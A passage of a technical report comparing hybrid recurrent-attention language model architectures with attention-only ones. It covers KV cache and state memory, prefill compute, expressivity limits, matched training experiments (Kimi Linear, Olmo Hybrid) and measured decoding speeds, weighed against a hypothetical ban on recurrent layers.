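The baseline also depends on how many bits the cache uses for each number. If the all-attention version of Qwen3.5-4B stored its cache at 4 bits, the cache would grow exactly as fast as the hybrid's does at 16. Shin found that Qwen3.5-4B loses almost no accuracy with a 4-bit cache, solving 59.5% of 200 school mathematics problems, against 60% at full precision. The hybrid can use a 4-bit cache too, which restores the fourfold difference in growth.

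The state is harder to shrink. Storing it at 8 bits cut the share of solved problems to 34.5%. Rounding errors can build up in the state because it goes back into the update at every token, whereas the error in a rounded key stays fixed. Shin restored the score to 60% by carrying each step's rounding error over to the next. The problem may be specific to how Gated DeltaNet overwrites old values, because Falcon-H1, a hybrid with Mamba-2 layers, lost no accuracy even with a 4-bit state. At long lengths this matters little to the comparison, since the state is a tiny part of total memory.

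### Reading the prompt

Prefill needs a separate calculation because arithmetic usually limits its speed. Doubling the prompt quadruples the work of comparing tokens in an attention layer, but only doubles the work in a recurrent one.

The saving is modest for short prompts, because most of the arithmetic in them doesn't involve comparing tokens. Each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, so the 4 billion weights of Qwen3.5-4B require about 8 billion operations per token, however long the prompt is. More than half of these weights are in the feed-forward layers, which a ban would not affect.

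Attention requires additional operations. Qwen3.5-4B has 16 query heads of size 256 in each attention layer, or 4,096 numbers per query. Comparing a query with one earlier token and adding up the values takes about four operations for each of those numbers. In a prompt of n tokens, the average token has n/2 tokens before it, so one attention layer needs about 8,192 × n operations per token. The hybrid has 8 such layers, and the all-attention version has 32. The hybrid's 24 recurrent layers add roughly 0.1 billion operations per token at any prompt length.

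| Prompt | Hybrid, operations per token | All-attention version, operations per token | Saving from recurrence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 tokens | 8.2 billion | 8.5 billion | 4% |
| 8,000 tokens | 8.6 billion | 10.1 billion | 15% |
| 128,000 tokens | 16.5 billion | 41.6 billion | 60% |

In the all-attention version, comparing tokens doesn't take as much computation as applying all the weights until about 30,000 tokens. The table is again a simplified count that ignores how efficiently a GPU runs each kind of operation. The chunked form of a recurrent layer also does some extra computation to run in parallel.

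Han and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for their own models. They say linear attention's advantage becomes pronounced at about 8,000 tokens. Their models are mixtures of experts, which contain many alternative feed-forward blocks and use only a few for each token. Below 8,000 tokens, these blocks account for a large share of the computation.

This limits how much a ban could add to the cost of training. Developers do most of their pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text, on sequences of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, and Han and colleagues expect only a modest gain from linear attention at those lengths. The savings in memory traffic matter more in reinforcement learning, where the model has to generate long answers during training and decode is often the bottleneck.

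### Why a hybrid's cost still grows

Because a hybrid keeps some attention layers, its memory use and time per step still grow with the length of the text. Each additional 1,000 tokens adds 33 MB to the cache that Qwen3.5-4B rereads at every step. At 262,144 tokens the cache is 8.6 GB, larger than the weights.

If all 32 layers were Gated DeltaNet layers, each user would need 34 MB of memory at any text length. With 16 users at 128,000 tokens each, a decoding step would then fetch about 8.5 GB, compared with 75.5 GB for the hybrid and 276 GB for the all-attention version. By this calculation, the purely recurrent model would be 9 times as fast as the hybrid and 32 times as fast as the all-attention version, and its advantage would keep growing without limit as the text gets longer.

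Many of the most impressive theoretical claims for recurrence are about purely recurrent models. A hybrid's ceiling is its total number of layers divided by its number of attention layers. That is 4 for Qwen3.5-4B, 3.9 for K3, and 8 for the larger of Han and colleagues' two models, which has one attention layer in every eight.

Developers can reduce the remaining growth by changing the attention layers. Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* describes K3.1 Pro, a November 2026 update that keeps the 69 recurrent layers and gives the other 24 sparse attention. For each new token, a learned selector picks at most 2,048 earlier positions for these 24 layers to attend to. As the text gets longer, the cache still grows and the selector has more positions to choose from, but the attention computation per token stops growing after 2,048 tokens.

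A model with no recurrent layers can also use sparse attention, which makes the advantage of recurrence look smaller. If the compressed entries in K3.1 Pro are as large as in K3, the model fetches about 1 million numbers per layer to read 2,048 of them. A recurrent layer must fetch its whole state, about 1.6 million numbers, and then write it back. Whether sparse attention takes less work overall depends on how much work it takes to select the entries.

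## What recurrent layers lose in matched training experiments

A smaller cache saves money only if the model still answers as well. If a hybrid needed more weights or more training to reach the same quality, part of that saving would disappear, and developers would lose less from a ban on recurrence than the memory figures suggest. Proofs can show what a type of layer is unable to compute. To see how much those limits matter on ordinary tasks, researchers can run matched experiments, in which they train models that are as similar as possible except for their layers.

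### What a fixed state cannot hold

The basic limit comes from counting. Suppose a model reads a string of n tokens and then has to repeat it. With a vocabulary of V tokens, there are V^n possible strings. A state of b bits can take only 2^b different values. If 2^b is smaller than V^n, two different strings must leave the model in the same state, and it will get at least one of them wrong. Copying without errors therefore requires

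b ≥ n log₂ V

With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, each token takes about 17 bits. Attention is not subject to this limit because its cache grows with the text. *Repeat After Me* (Jelassi, Brandfonbrener et al., 2024) developed this argument and showed that transformers can repeat long sequences that recurrent models with a fixed state cannot.

The counting limit is far too high to explain the failures seen in practice. The recurrent layers of Qwen3.5-4B hold 12.6 million numbers, or about 200 million bits at 16 bits each. That is enough for 12 million tokens, 45 times the longest text the model normally accepts. Keys start to collide well before that limit. Each of the model's 768 recurrent heads has keys of length 128, so it can store at most 128 key-value pairs without overlap, or 98,304 pairs across all heads.

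Trained recurrent models can fail well before their state runs out of room. Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Olmo Hybrid*, trained small models to read a list of bits and report the one at a given position. A purely recurrent model with Gated DeltaNet layers was right 83% of the time with 64 bits and 68% with 128, where guessing would give 50%. The transformer was nearly perfect and the hybrid was perfect. The recurrent model's state had plenty of room, since 128 bits fit into eight 16-bit numbers. The difficulty is writing many separate items into the state and reading back exactly one.

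Writing out its reasoning helps a recurrent model, but under mild assumptions from complexity theory, the model is still exponentially weaker on algorithmic problems than a transformer that also writes out its reasoning. *A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention* (Ye, He and colleagues, 2026) summarises this result from *RNNs are not Transformers (Yet)* (Wen and colleagues). Giving the recurrent model a way to retrieve earlier text, such as attention layers, narrows the gap.

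This is the main reason developers keep some attention in a hybrid, though they may not need much. *Expressivity-Efficiency Tradeoffs for Hybrid Sequence Models* (2026) proves that one Mamba layer and two sliding-window attention layers can solve a form of associative recall, in which the model sees pairs such as "A 1, C 3, B 0" and must later answer 0 for B. The model succeeds with 99% probability on random text, and the window it needs depends mainly on the size of the vocabulary. Real text is not random, so the proof shows that such a model is possible but doesn't show how to build one for practical use.

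### Several lookups in a row

Some questions require a chain of lookups. To find out which floor Ana's manager works on, a reader has to find the manager in one table and the manager's floor in another. Ye and colleagues studied a formal version with L lookups. The prompt gives the tables in reverse order, so a layer that reads from left to right processes the table for the last lookup before the earlier lookups have determined which entry to use.

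They proved that a hybrid with L − 1 attention layers cannot solve the task in a single pass, even with 2^(3L²) recurrent layers after each attention layer, whereas a model with L + 1 attention layers and no recurrent layers can. For two lookups (L = 2), a model with one attention layer and 4,096 recurrent layers fails, while a model with three attention layers succeeds. Chen and colleagues had already shown in 2025 that a model with only L attention layers fails. The new finding is that adding recurrent layers, even in these numbers, doesn't make up for the missing attention layers.

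The proof has a condition, however, which makes it irrelevant at realistic lengths:

H d p ≤ n^(2^(−4L−2))

Here H is the number of heads, d is the size of each head, p is the number of bits per number, and n is the length of the text in tokens. For two lookups, the exponent is 1/1024. A single head of size 128 at 16 bits makes the left side 2,048, so the text would need at least 2^11,264 tokens for the right side to reach that value. At a million tokens, the right side is 1.01.

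*Improving the Expressive Power of Hybrid Sequence Models via Multi-Hop Retrieval* (2026) points out this weakness and proves a stronger bound for hybrids with one attention layer, whose capacity must grow at least in proportion to √n however many recurrent layers they have. At a million tokens, √n is 1,000, which is much closer to the dimensions of real models but still small next to them.

Ye and colleagues also caution that their task is theoretical and that its implications need to be confirmed in practice. Chen and colleagues proved that even a one-layer transformer can solve the task if it can write down each intermediate answer. The designs that a ban would leave also have limits. One task is to detect whether a list contains two numbers that add up to zero, counting in a circle like the hours on a clock. Ye and colleagues prove that a single layer of block-based sparse attention needs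 capacity in proportion to the size of its blocks to do this, while a full-attention layer needs only one tiny head.

### Tracking a changing state

Recurrent layers can have an advantage when a text describes a series of changes. In a shell game, someone swaps cups, and the player has to know where each cup ends up. The order of the swaps matters, so the natural method is to remember the current arrangement and update it after each swap. Program code often has the same structure, as when a line like "a, c = c, e" reassigns variables.

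A transformer with a fixed number of layers cannot do this for an unlimited number of swaps, if a widely held conjecture in complexity theory (TC⁰ ≠ NC¹) is true. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (2024), an earlier paper by Merrill with other co-authors, showed that the recurrent layers S4 and Mamba have the same limitation. These layers update their memory mainly by scaling it, and the order of the scaling factors doesn't change their product, whereas the order of swaps can change the result.

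Gated DeltaNet can do more because it multiplies the state by a matrix that depends on the current key k. With full-strength correction, the matrix is I − kkᵀ, which erases whatever the state held under that key. Doubling the correction gives I − 2kkᵀ. For the key k = (1, −1)/√2, this works out to

I − 2kkᵀ = [[0, 1], [1, 0]]

which exchanges two entries of the memory, exactly as a swap of two cups does. Theorists call this the negative-eigenvalue version.

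Merrill and colleagues (2026) tested the doubled correction on short programs that shuffle five variables. The recurrent model and the hybrid were nearly perfect at every length tested, up to 128 updates, while the transformer's accuracy fell quickly as the programs got longer. Without the doubling, the recurrent model got 22% right at 128 updates, about what guessing among five values would give. In a combined task, models had to track shuffled pointers and use them to look up a bit in a list. Only the hybrid with the doubled correction could do both.

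So a ban would remove a real ability, but most current hybrids lack it in this form. According to Merrill and colleagues, Qwen3-Next, Kimi Linear and Qwen3.5 all use the version without negative eigenvalues. The proof that transformers fail depends on the unproven conjecture and applies to a single pass without written reasoning. *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders* (2026) proves its result without a conjecture and covers models that write out intermediate steps. There the hybrid's advantage is a shorter scratchpad, so a developer limited to attention could make up for the missing ability by generating more tokens.

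### Small models trained alike

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) report the largest set of controlled comparisons in *A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention*. They trained 72 models, half with 340 million weights on 20 billion tokens and half with 1.3 billion weights on 100 billion tokens. They tested six kinds of recurrent layer, both alone and with one attention layer for every 3, 6, 12 or 24 recurrent layers.

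The mix of layers hardly affected ordinary language ability. On six standard tests of language and common sense, the larger transformer averaged 54.8%, and the best hybrid of each kind averaged between 54.7% and 56.5%. The small leads are partly due to selection, because the comparison uses the best of several ratios for each recurrent layer but only one transformer.

Recall depended on the ratio of attention to recurrent layers. On RULER, a set of tests that measure how well a model retrieves facts hidden in a long text, the transformer scored about 42%, while purely recurrent models scored roughly 10% to 35%. Increasing the share of attention layers from one in 25 to one in four nearly doubled the score, bringing most of the hybrids close to the transformer or above it. At their best ratios, hybrids using Gated DeltaNet or HGRN-2, another gated layer, beat the transformer by 2 to 5 points.

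Recall also depended on the type of recurrent layer. RetNet, whose memory fades at a fixed rate, had almost no recall even with attention layers added. Wang and colleagues used it to represent Lightning Attention, which works the same way and has been used in much larger hybrids. It is unclear whether those larger hybrids would also have poor recall, because the team's models had at most 1.3 billion weights and handled at most 4,096 tokens. The 340-million-weight models were too weak at recall to be worth comparing.

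*Hybrid Architectures for Language Models* (Bae, Acun and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, matched training compute instead of training data. Its main models had about a billion weights and were trained on 8,000-token sequences, using the same 4.5 × 10^20 operations of compute. Hybrids of Mamba-2 and attention beat pure transformers and pure Mamba models by up to 2.9% in accuracy, and also outperformed models that mix full and sliding-window attention. The hybrids retrieved facts from long texts more reliably than either pure design.

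Recurrent models compare better with transformers when compute is matched than when training data is matched. At this size and length, the transformer needs about 18% more operations than Mamba to train on the same text, so Mamba can be trained on more text for the same compute. That comparison is fair for a developer who pays by the operation, but part of the quality gain then comes from the compute saving. Mamba also saves memory, with a pure Mamba model's memory taking up 13.4 MiB, compared with 256 MiB for the transformer's cache. A hybrid falls in between, depending on how many attention layers it keeps.

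### Kimi Linear

Moonshot's own experiment most closely matches the choice a developer would face under a ban, because its baseline already had a compressed cache. *Kimi Linear* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compares a model that used latent attention throughout with a hybrid that had three Kimi Delta Attention layers for each latent-attention layer. A third model used Gated DeltaNet as its recurrent layer. All three had 48 billion weights, with 3 billion active for each token, and trained on the same 1.4 trillion tokens.

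| Test | Latent attention throughout | Gated DeltaNet hybrid | Kimi Delta Attention hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge and reasoning) | 47.2 | 47.9 | 51.0 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 83.7 | 81.7 | 83.9 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science), after fine-tuning | 57.1 | 58.6 | 62.1 |
| EvalPlus (programming), after fine-tuning | 62.6 | 62.5 | 61.0 |
| RULER at 128K tokens | 81.3 | 80.5 | 84.3 |
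| LongBench v2 (questions on long documents) | 36.1 | 32.6 | 35.0 |
| Average of eight long-text scores | 52.2 | 51.2 | 54.5 |

The tables in *Kimi Linear* contain 34 scores for each model. The Kimi Delta Attention hybrid beats latent attention on 28 of them, ties on one and loses on five, three of which are long-text tests. The abstract therefore slightly overstates the results when it claims a sizeable lead "across all evaluated tasks". The hybrid's lead in the long-text average also depends on a change to its attention layers. Moonshot removed their explicit position signals and relied on the recurrent layers to track order. A version that kept those signals averaged 51.8, slightly below the model without recurrence.

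The choice of recurrent layer seems to matter about as much as the choice between recurrence and attention. The Gated DeltaNet hybrid did better than latent attention on many short tests but worse on long texts. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports that switching from Gated DeltaNet to Kimi Delta Attention, another recurrent layer, raised mathematics scores by about 2 to 6 points in models with 5 to 15 billion weights.

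Moonshot also varied the share of attention layers in smaller models and measured perplexity on held-out text. Perplexity is lower when a model predicts text better. The model with no recurrent layers scored 5.77. Three recurrent layers per attention layer gave the best result, 5.65, and equal numbers gave 5.66. Fifteen recurrent layers per attention layer gave 5.82, worse than no recurrence at all. Han and colleagues also found that hybrids beat pure attention in their fitted loss curves, and they chose seven recurrent layers per attention layer for their larger model. Training loss may be a poor guide for choosing this ratio, since in Moonshot's test the seven-to-one mix matched the best training result but did worse on the held-out text.

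**Cache and speed.** The hybrid has about a quarter as many attention layers, so it needs up to 75% less KV cache. In the timing tests in *Kimi Linear* (2025), the hybrid and the latent-attention model had similar prefill speeds from 4,000 to 16,000 tokens, but the hybrid was 2.3 times as fast at 512,000 tokens and 2.9 times as fast at a million. When decoding at a million tokens, the hybrid took 1.84 milliseconds per token and the latent-attention model took 11.48, which is the source of Moonshot's 6.3-fold figure for Kimi Delta Attention.

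The 6.3-fold speedup relies on larger batches, which the smaller cache makes possible. With one user at a time, the hybrid was only 2.2 times as fast, which fits well with a count of the bytes each model reads per step. At 16 bits, the active weights take up about 6 GB. If the compressed cache entries hold 512 numbers, as in K3, a million tokens add about 29 GB for the 27 layers of the latent-attention model and 7.5 GB for the hybrid's 7. The hybrid should then be at most 2.6 times as fast. Larger batches would help it most if it shared its weight reads among very many users while the other model served only one. Even then, it would be (6 + 29) / 7.5, or 4.7, times as fast, so batching alone does not explain the 6.3.

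The quality and speed results also come from different text lengths. The matched models were tested on long texts at 128,000 tokens, where the hybrid decoded about 4 times as fast as the attention-only model. The largest speed-ups are at a million tokens, but the released model that accepts texts that long was trained on 5.7 trillion tokens and has no attention-only counterpart for comparison. Raschka notes that Moonshot was still confident enough to scale the design up for K3.

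### Olmo Hybrid and the effect of scale

In April 2026, the Allen Institute for AI published a comparison with more than four times as much training data. Merrill and colleagues replaced three quarters of the attention layers in Olmo 3, a 7-billion-weight transformer, with Gated DeltaNet layers, and trained the new model on up to 6 trillion tokens. It matched Olmo 3's loss on web text with 35% fewer tokens, and its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, with 49% fewer.

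The recurrent layers replaced sliding-window layers, so the baseline was already more efficient than full attention, and the comparison bears directly on what developers would lose under a ban. The match is imperfect because the hybrid has 7.0 billion weights to Olmo 3's 6.8 billion, and the team used different data and a larger batch size in the middle phase of training. After the first phase, the hybrid scored higher than Olmo 3 in mathematics (27.0 to 23.3) but lower in programming (17.1 to 19.6). After the middle phase, it led in all five main categories.

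On RULER, the hybrid scored 3 points lower than Olmo 3 at 4,000 tokens and 6 points higher at 64,000 when both models were adapted to long texts by the same method. The paper's headline gain of 14.1 points at 64,000 tokens includes a further change, again the removal of explicit position signals, which the team did not try on Olmo 3. In both this experiment and Moonshot's, a large part of the long-text gain comes from changing how the model represents order. That change may depend on recurrent layers to work, but neither team tested it on the model without them.

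These results can be used to estimate how much more training developers would need under a ban. Moonshot fitted curves to five pairs of smaller models and found that latent attention needs about 16% more training compute to reach the hybrid's loss, even though the team tuned the settings for latent attention and reused them for the hybrid. In the Olmo comparison, the hybrid needed 35% fewer tokens than the transformer, which means the transformer needed 54% more than the hybrid.

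It is uncertain whether this penalty grows or shrinks as models get larger. Merrill and colleagues trained matched models from 60 million to 1 billion weights and projected that a transformer would need 1.3 times as many tokens as a hybrid at 1 billion weights and 1.9 times as many at 70 billion. Moonshot's curves point the other way. They are

latent attention: loss = 2.3092 × C^(−0.0536)

hybrid: loss = 2.2879 × C^(−0.0527)

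where C is training compute in petaflop/s-days, each equal to a day of computing at 10^15 operations per second. The loss of the latent-attention model falls slightly faster. The extra compute it needs drops from 19% at C = 1 to 14% at C = 10, and would vanish near C = 30,000. The exponents are so close that this could be noise. The Olmo projection is uncertain too: at 10^22 operations the predicted difference in loss is 0.042 in the hybrid's favour, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.14 in its favour to 0.06 against it.

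Results for Mamba also differ between studies. In Merrill and colleagues' tests at 1 billion weights, the Mamba-2 hybrid did worse than the transformer, with 0.698 bits per byte of text against 0.682 (lower is better), while the Gated DeltaNet hybrid reached 0.669. Bae and colleagues found Mamba-2 hybrids ahead at a similar size. Differences in how the two teams matched their models may explain this. It is also unclear why Gated DeltaNet helps. Merrill and colleagues suggest that its ability to track changes lets it learn more from the same text, but the version without negative eigenvalues, which failed their tracking test, improved with scale almost as well.

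Average scores can hide what a recurrent layer loses. In Wang and colleagues' models, language accuracy changed by less than 1% across ratios, while recall nearly doubled. Merrill and colleagues' purely recurrent Gated DeltaNet models predicted text better than transformers at every size up to 1 billion weights, but the same type of layer could not reliably look up one bit in a list of 128. Other failures may appear only in larger models. The Chinese developer MiniMax found that a hybrid that had looked as good as full attention in small tests was weaker at multi-step reasoning when larger.

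## Measured speed, delay and memory on single machines

Counting bytes and operations gives an upper limit on what recurrent layers can save. Timed tests show how much of that saving real software achieves. The results depend on the machine, the length of the text, the number of users and the attention model used for comparison.

They also depend on the kind of speed. Time to first token is the wait while the model reads the prompt, and someone who pastes in a long contract notices it most. Time per token determines how fast the rest of the answer appears, which matters to anyone waiting for thousands of tokens of reasoning or for a coding agent to finish. Users notice total throughput only indirectly, through prices and usage limits, because it largely determines what each token costs the operator.

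### Time to first token

Mitra, Karami and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing State Space Model and Hybrid Language Model Performance with Long Context*, tested small models on an RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card. With a prompt of 57,000 tokens, the transformer Qwen2.5-1.5B took 8.24 seconds to produce its first token. Falcon-H1-1.5B, which runs attention and Mamba-2 side by side in each layer, took 2.95 seconds, and the purely recurrent Mamba2-1.3B took 1.35 seconds. However, Mamba2 was a much weaker model, scoring 36.3% on the knowledge test MMLU compared with Qwen's 61.1%.

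Recurrent and state-space models lose their speed advantage on short prompts. In a comparison of two smaller models, Qwen2.5-0.5B produced its first token 1.9 times as fast as Mamba2-780m on a short prompt, but Mamba2 was 2.65 times as fast at 32,000 tokens. The matched models in Kimi Linear hardly differed in prefill speed up to 16,000 tokens.

At 57,000 tokens, Qwen needs only about three times as many operations as Mamba2, so arithmetic alone does not explain the sixfold gap between them. Mitra and colleagues gave the transformers FlashAttention, a fast attention program, but ran all the models in the basic Hugging Face software rather than an optimised serving engine. Qwen probably ran less efficiently than it could have.

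Chen, Thai and colleagues (2026) made a more closely matched comparison in *Hybrid Linear Attention Done Right*. They converted Qwen3-1.7B into a hybrid called HypeNet by replacing three quarters of its attention layers with Lightning Attention. On one A800 GPU with a single user, HypeNet processed a 512,000-token prompt 3.4 times as fast as the original. At a million tokens, the original ran out of memory.

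### Time per token for one user

HypeNet also generated text 3.0 times as fast as Qwen3-1.7B at 512,000 tokens, close to the limit of about 3.3 times set by the amount of data each model must read per step. Qwen3-1.7B's cache grows by 115 KB per token and reaches 60 GB at that length, while the hybrid HypeNet keeps a quarter of this, or 15 GB. Both models also read 3 to 4 GB of weights at each step.

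*Fixed State, Long Reach* (2026) compares three models, each with about 3 billion weights and trained on the same 300 billion tokens. One has 28 attention layers, one has 28 Mamba-2 layers, and the third is a hybrid with 5 attention and 23 Mamba-2 layers. All three are block-diffusion models, which write 32 tokens at a time and refine each block over several passes (16 in the speed tests). Each pass has to read the cache or the state, much as a decoding step does.

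On one H100 with a single user, a pass at the start of a text takes 5.6 milliseconds in the attention model and 6.8 in the Mamba model. At 256,000 tokens, the Mamba model still takes 6.8 milliseconds, while the hybrid takes 10.7 and the attention model 29.3. At that length, the Mamba model uses 7.7 GB of memory, the hybrid 21.5 GB and the attention model 82 GB.

Between the shortest and the longest text, a pass slows by 23.8 milliseconds in the attention model and 4.2 in the hybrid. The ratio of these slowdowns is about 5.6, which almost exactly matches the 28-to-5 ratio of the models' byte counts. The hybrid is only 2.7 times as fast at the longest length because each pass also includes about 6 milliseconds of work that does not depend on the length of the text.

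The attention code in this test read the cache at close to the H100's full bandwidth, but the attention design was wasteful. Each of the 20 heads stores its own keys and values, so the cache grows by 287 KB per token, more than twice as fast as in the much larger LLaMA-3 8B. If groups of five heads shared keys and values, the cache at 256,000 tokens would shrink from 75 GB to 15 GB, and a pass would take about 10 milliseconds. The Mamba model's speed advantage would then drop from 4.3 times to about 1.5 times, and the hybrid's, with the same sharing, from 2.7 times to 1.4 times.

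It's also doubtful that any of the three models could use a text of that length, since they were trained on texts of 1,024 tokens. At 16,000 tokens, the Mamba model found a hidden passkey 22% of the time and the attention model never did.

Chaturvedi, Shroff and colleagues (2026), in *Training Hybrid Block Diffusion Language Models with Partial Bidirectionality*, timed a smaller block-diffusion hybrid, with 700 million weights, on one A100 with a single user. They used random weights, which are fine for measuring speed but not answer quality. At 256 tokens, the hybrid produced 1,146 tokens per second and the attention model produced 1,935. The hybrid was still 7% slower at 16,000 tokens, but it was 1.9 times as fast as the attention model at 32,000, 4.0 times as fast at 200,000 and 3.7 times as fast at 262,000.

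Software seems to explain part of the jump between 16,000 and 32,000 tokens. The attention model's time per token rises 2.6-fold there, although doubling the text can at most double the cache to read. If the time had only doubled, the hybrid would have been faster by a factor of 1.4 at 32,000 tokens. The paper's abstract also gives a factor of 19.7, but that figure measures the benefit of caching, because it compares the hybrid with an older recurrent hybrid that recomputes the whole text on every pass.

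### Total throughput

Recurrent models do best when a machine serves many users at once. In *Attention to Mamba*, Moudgil, Huang and colleagues (2026) converted the transformer Pythia-1B into a purely recurrent model, HedgeMamba, by first training new layers to imitate the old ones. HedgeMamba predicts text almost as well as Pythia, with a perplexity of 14.01 against 13.86, but it scores 33% against Pythia's 42% on Lambada, which tests recall of earlier words. They timed both models on one A100 with prompts of 1,000 to 16,000 tokens, counting only the time taken to generate the next 128 tokens.

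With one user, Pythia was more than twice as fast as HedgeMamba at every length. At 16,000 tokens, it produced 54 tokens per second and HedgeMamba produced 25. When each model ran at the best batch size tested, HedgeMamba was 8.5 times as fast, which is the speed-up the paper reports. It reached 850 tokens per second with 32 users, while Pythia reached 100 with four and ran out of memory with eight.

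But Pythia is a weak baseline. None of its heads share keys and values, so its cache grows by 131 KB per token, as fast as LLaMA-3 8B's, which has eight times as many weights. With LLaMA-3's fourfold sharing, Pythia could have served 16 users with the cache traffic of four. If each step still took the same time, HedgeMamba's lead at 16,000 tokens would have been about twofold.

The 14-fold figure in *Fixed State, Long Reach* also comes from comparing different batch sizes. At 256,000 tokens, the Mamba model produced 1,593 tokens per second while writing eight texts at once, and the attention model, which had room for only one, produced 114. For a single text, the Mamba model's throughput was 2.6 times as high as the attention model's, and writing eight at once raised it another 5.4 times. The 2.6 is lower than the 4.3 for a single pass because it averages over the whole text, including the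 early part, when the attention model's cache is still small. The Mamba model used about 8 GB of the 80 GB available, so it could have written many more than eight texts at once. With shared keys and values, the attention model could have fitted four texts.

Microsoft's SambaY design saves memory by combining recurrence with a shared attention cache. The first half of the model mixes Mamba layers with sliding-window attention and ends with one full-attention layer. The second half stores no cache of its own. Half of its token-mixing layers read the cache of that full-attention layer, and the others reuse the output of the last Mamba layer through a gate that takes little compute.

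*Decoder-Hybrid-Decoder Architecture for Efficient Reasoning with Long Generation* (2025) compares Phi4-mini-Flash, a 3.8-billion-weight model of this kind, with Phi4-mini, a transformer of the same size. On one A100 with up to 16 simultaneous requests, Phi4-mini-Flash had up to 10 times the throughput when writing about 32,000 tokens after a short prompt. It was already faster for answers of 4,000 tokens. The speed test used random weights, but the trained Phi4-mini-Flash beat Phi4-mini on seven of eight quality tests.

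The reduction in cache traffic can't fully explain a tenfold gain. All 32 layers of Phi4-mini read a full-length cache, at 2,048 numbers per token each. Only nine of the 32 layers in Phi4-mini-Flash do so, at 2,560 numbers each, so cache traffic falls by a factor of 2.8. Lack of memory may account for much of the rest. Sixteen texts of 32,000 tokens need 69 GB of cache in Phi4-mini, and with about 8 GB of weights, that nearly fills the card. The server may have had to interrupt requests and recompute their caches. Phi4-mini-Flash needs less than 3 GB of cache for the same texts, mostly because its layers share one cache, and sharing a cache doesn't require recurrence.

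### The results by text length

The table shows how fast each recurrent model generates text compared with its attention counterpart. A value below 1 means attention was faster. All columns are for one user unless stated otherwise, and the two 3B columns compare the time per pass.

| Text length in tokens | HedgeMamba | HedgeMamba, best batch size | 700M hybrid | 3B hybrid | 3B Mamba | Other tests |
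|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 300 | – | – | 0.6 | 0.85 | 0.8 | – |
| 1K | 0.4 | 0.66 | 0.55 | – | – | – |
| 2K | 0.4 | 1.15 | 0.6 | – | – | – |
| 4K | 0.4 | 2.35 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.9 | – |
| 8K | 0.45 | 4.5 | 0.8 | – | – | – |
| 16K | 0.5 | 8.5 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | – |
| 32K | – | out of range | 1.9 | – | – | 3.0 (Mamba2-780m); up to 10 (Phi4-mini-Flash, up to 16 users) |
| 64K | – | – | 2.6 | 1.5 | 1.75 | – |
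| 128K | – | – | 3.2 | 2.0 | 2.6 | – |
| 256K | – | – | 3.7 | 2.7 | 4.3 | – |
| 512K | – | – | – | – | – | 3.0 (HypeNet) |

The measured gains broadly match the calculation, growing with the length of the text and the number of users. For one user, the gains are large only at lengths that few requests reach. A text of 256,000 tokens is roughly 200,000 words, or two long novels, while an ordinary chat falls in the first few rows of the table.

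On short texts, recurrent models were often 10% to 60% slower than attention models, although by the byte count they should be about equally fast. The main reason seems to be immature kernels, the small programs that carry out each operation on a GPU. Engineers have spent years tuning the kernels for attention. According to Mitra and colleagues, Mamba's kernels do much of their work on individual numbers, while GPUs are fastest at multiplying large matrices. Mamba's kernels also create more intermediate data than fits in the GPU's fast on-chip memory.

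Starting a kernel takes time too. *Harness Engineering for LLM-Driven GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) lists this launch overhead among the main sources of delay in decoding with Gated DeltaNet. It probably also slowed HedgeMamba, which took about 40 milliseconds per step whether it served one user or 32. An A100 can read the model's weights in about one millisecond, so memory traffic doesn't explain nearly all of that time. The 3B tests removed launch overhead by recording the whole sequence of kernels in advance. In those tests, the Mamba model took only 22% longer than the attention model on the shortest texts. Some of that gap comes from the Mamba model's 13% more weights, and some from block diffusion, which makes each Mamba layer process the current block in both directions.

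Training tests can have the same problem. In *Prototype Transformer* (2026), a LLaMA-style model trained 4.6 times as fast as a Mamba model of the same depth and width. Mamba needs no more arithmetic than attention for the same text, so a gap that large reflects the code more than recurrence.

Writing the state also adds memory traffic. *The State Is Not the Bottleneck* (2026) describes a chip design that loads each layer's state, updates it and writes it out again for every token. In Qwen3.5-4B, this moves about 50 MB per token for each user at 16 bits. State traffic would equal the 8 GB of weights at around 160 users, so it matters for large batches of short texts but hardly at all for a single user. *DeltaLog* (2026) reduces this traffic in software by keeping recent updates in a small log and merging them into the state only at intervals.

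Most of these models are also far smaller than the ones companies sell, which distorts the results in both directions. Fixed delays take up a larger share of each step in a small model, which hides the benefit of a smaller cache. But the cache is also larger relative to the weights, which exaggerates the benefit. At 16,000 tokens, one user's cache is about the size of the model's weights in Pythia-1B, but only about an eighth of their size in LLaMA-3 8B. Kimi Linear, with 48 billion weights, is the largest model timed against a matched attention model. With one user and a million tokens, it was 2.2 times as fast.

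### Compared with a sliding window

Except for the SambaY test, these tests compare models that have recurrent layers with models that use full attention, which covers the whole text, in every layer. A developer under a ban could instead replace the recurrent layers with sliding-window attention and keep the full-attention layers.

Chen and colleagues timed individual layers processing prompts of increasing length on one A800. Lightning Attention took about as long as sliding-window attention with a window of 512 tokens. The other recurrent layers tested, including Mamba-2, were significantly slower. At this window size, a ban would therefore cause little or no loss of prefill speed. *On State Reduction in Linear Attention* (2026) notes that such timings leave out the rest of the model, such as the feed-forward layers. Those parts would be the same in both designs, so including them would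 shrink any relative difference.

The comparison is similar for decoding. A Lightning Attention layer in the smallest HypeNet model has 16 heads, each with a 128-by-128 state, so it reads and writes about 0.5 million numbers per token. A sliding-window layer with a 512-token window and the same model's 8 KV heads would read about 1 million, or 2 MB. Each full-attention layer reads 537 MB at 128,000 tokens, so replacing the Lightning Attention layers with sliding-window layers would barely change the total memory traffic.

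Developers would more likely lose quality. The SambaY experiments also included models of about 1 billion weights, trained on 32,000-token sequences using 64 A100 GPUs. A transformer with sliding-window attention in three of every four layers processed 1.46 million tokens per second, compared with 1.11 million for SambaY and 0.89 million for full attention. But on tests of finding facts hidden in 32,000 tokens of text, the sliding-window model averaged 34% and SambaY averaged 43%.

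## What happens to the gains in large-scale serving

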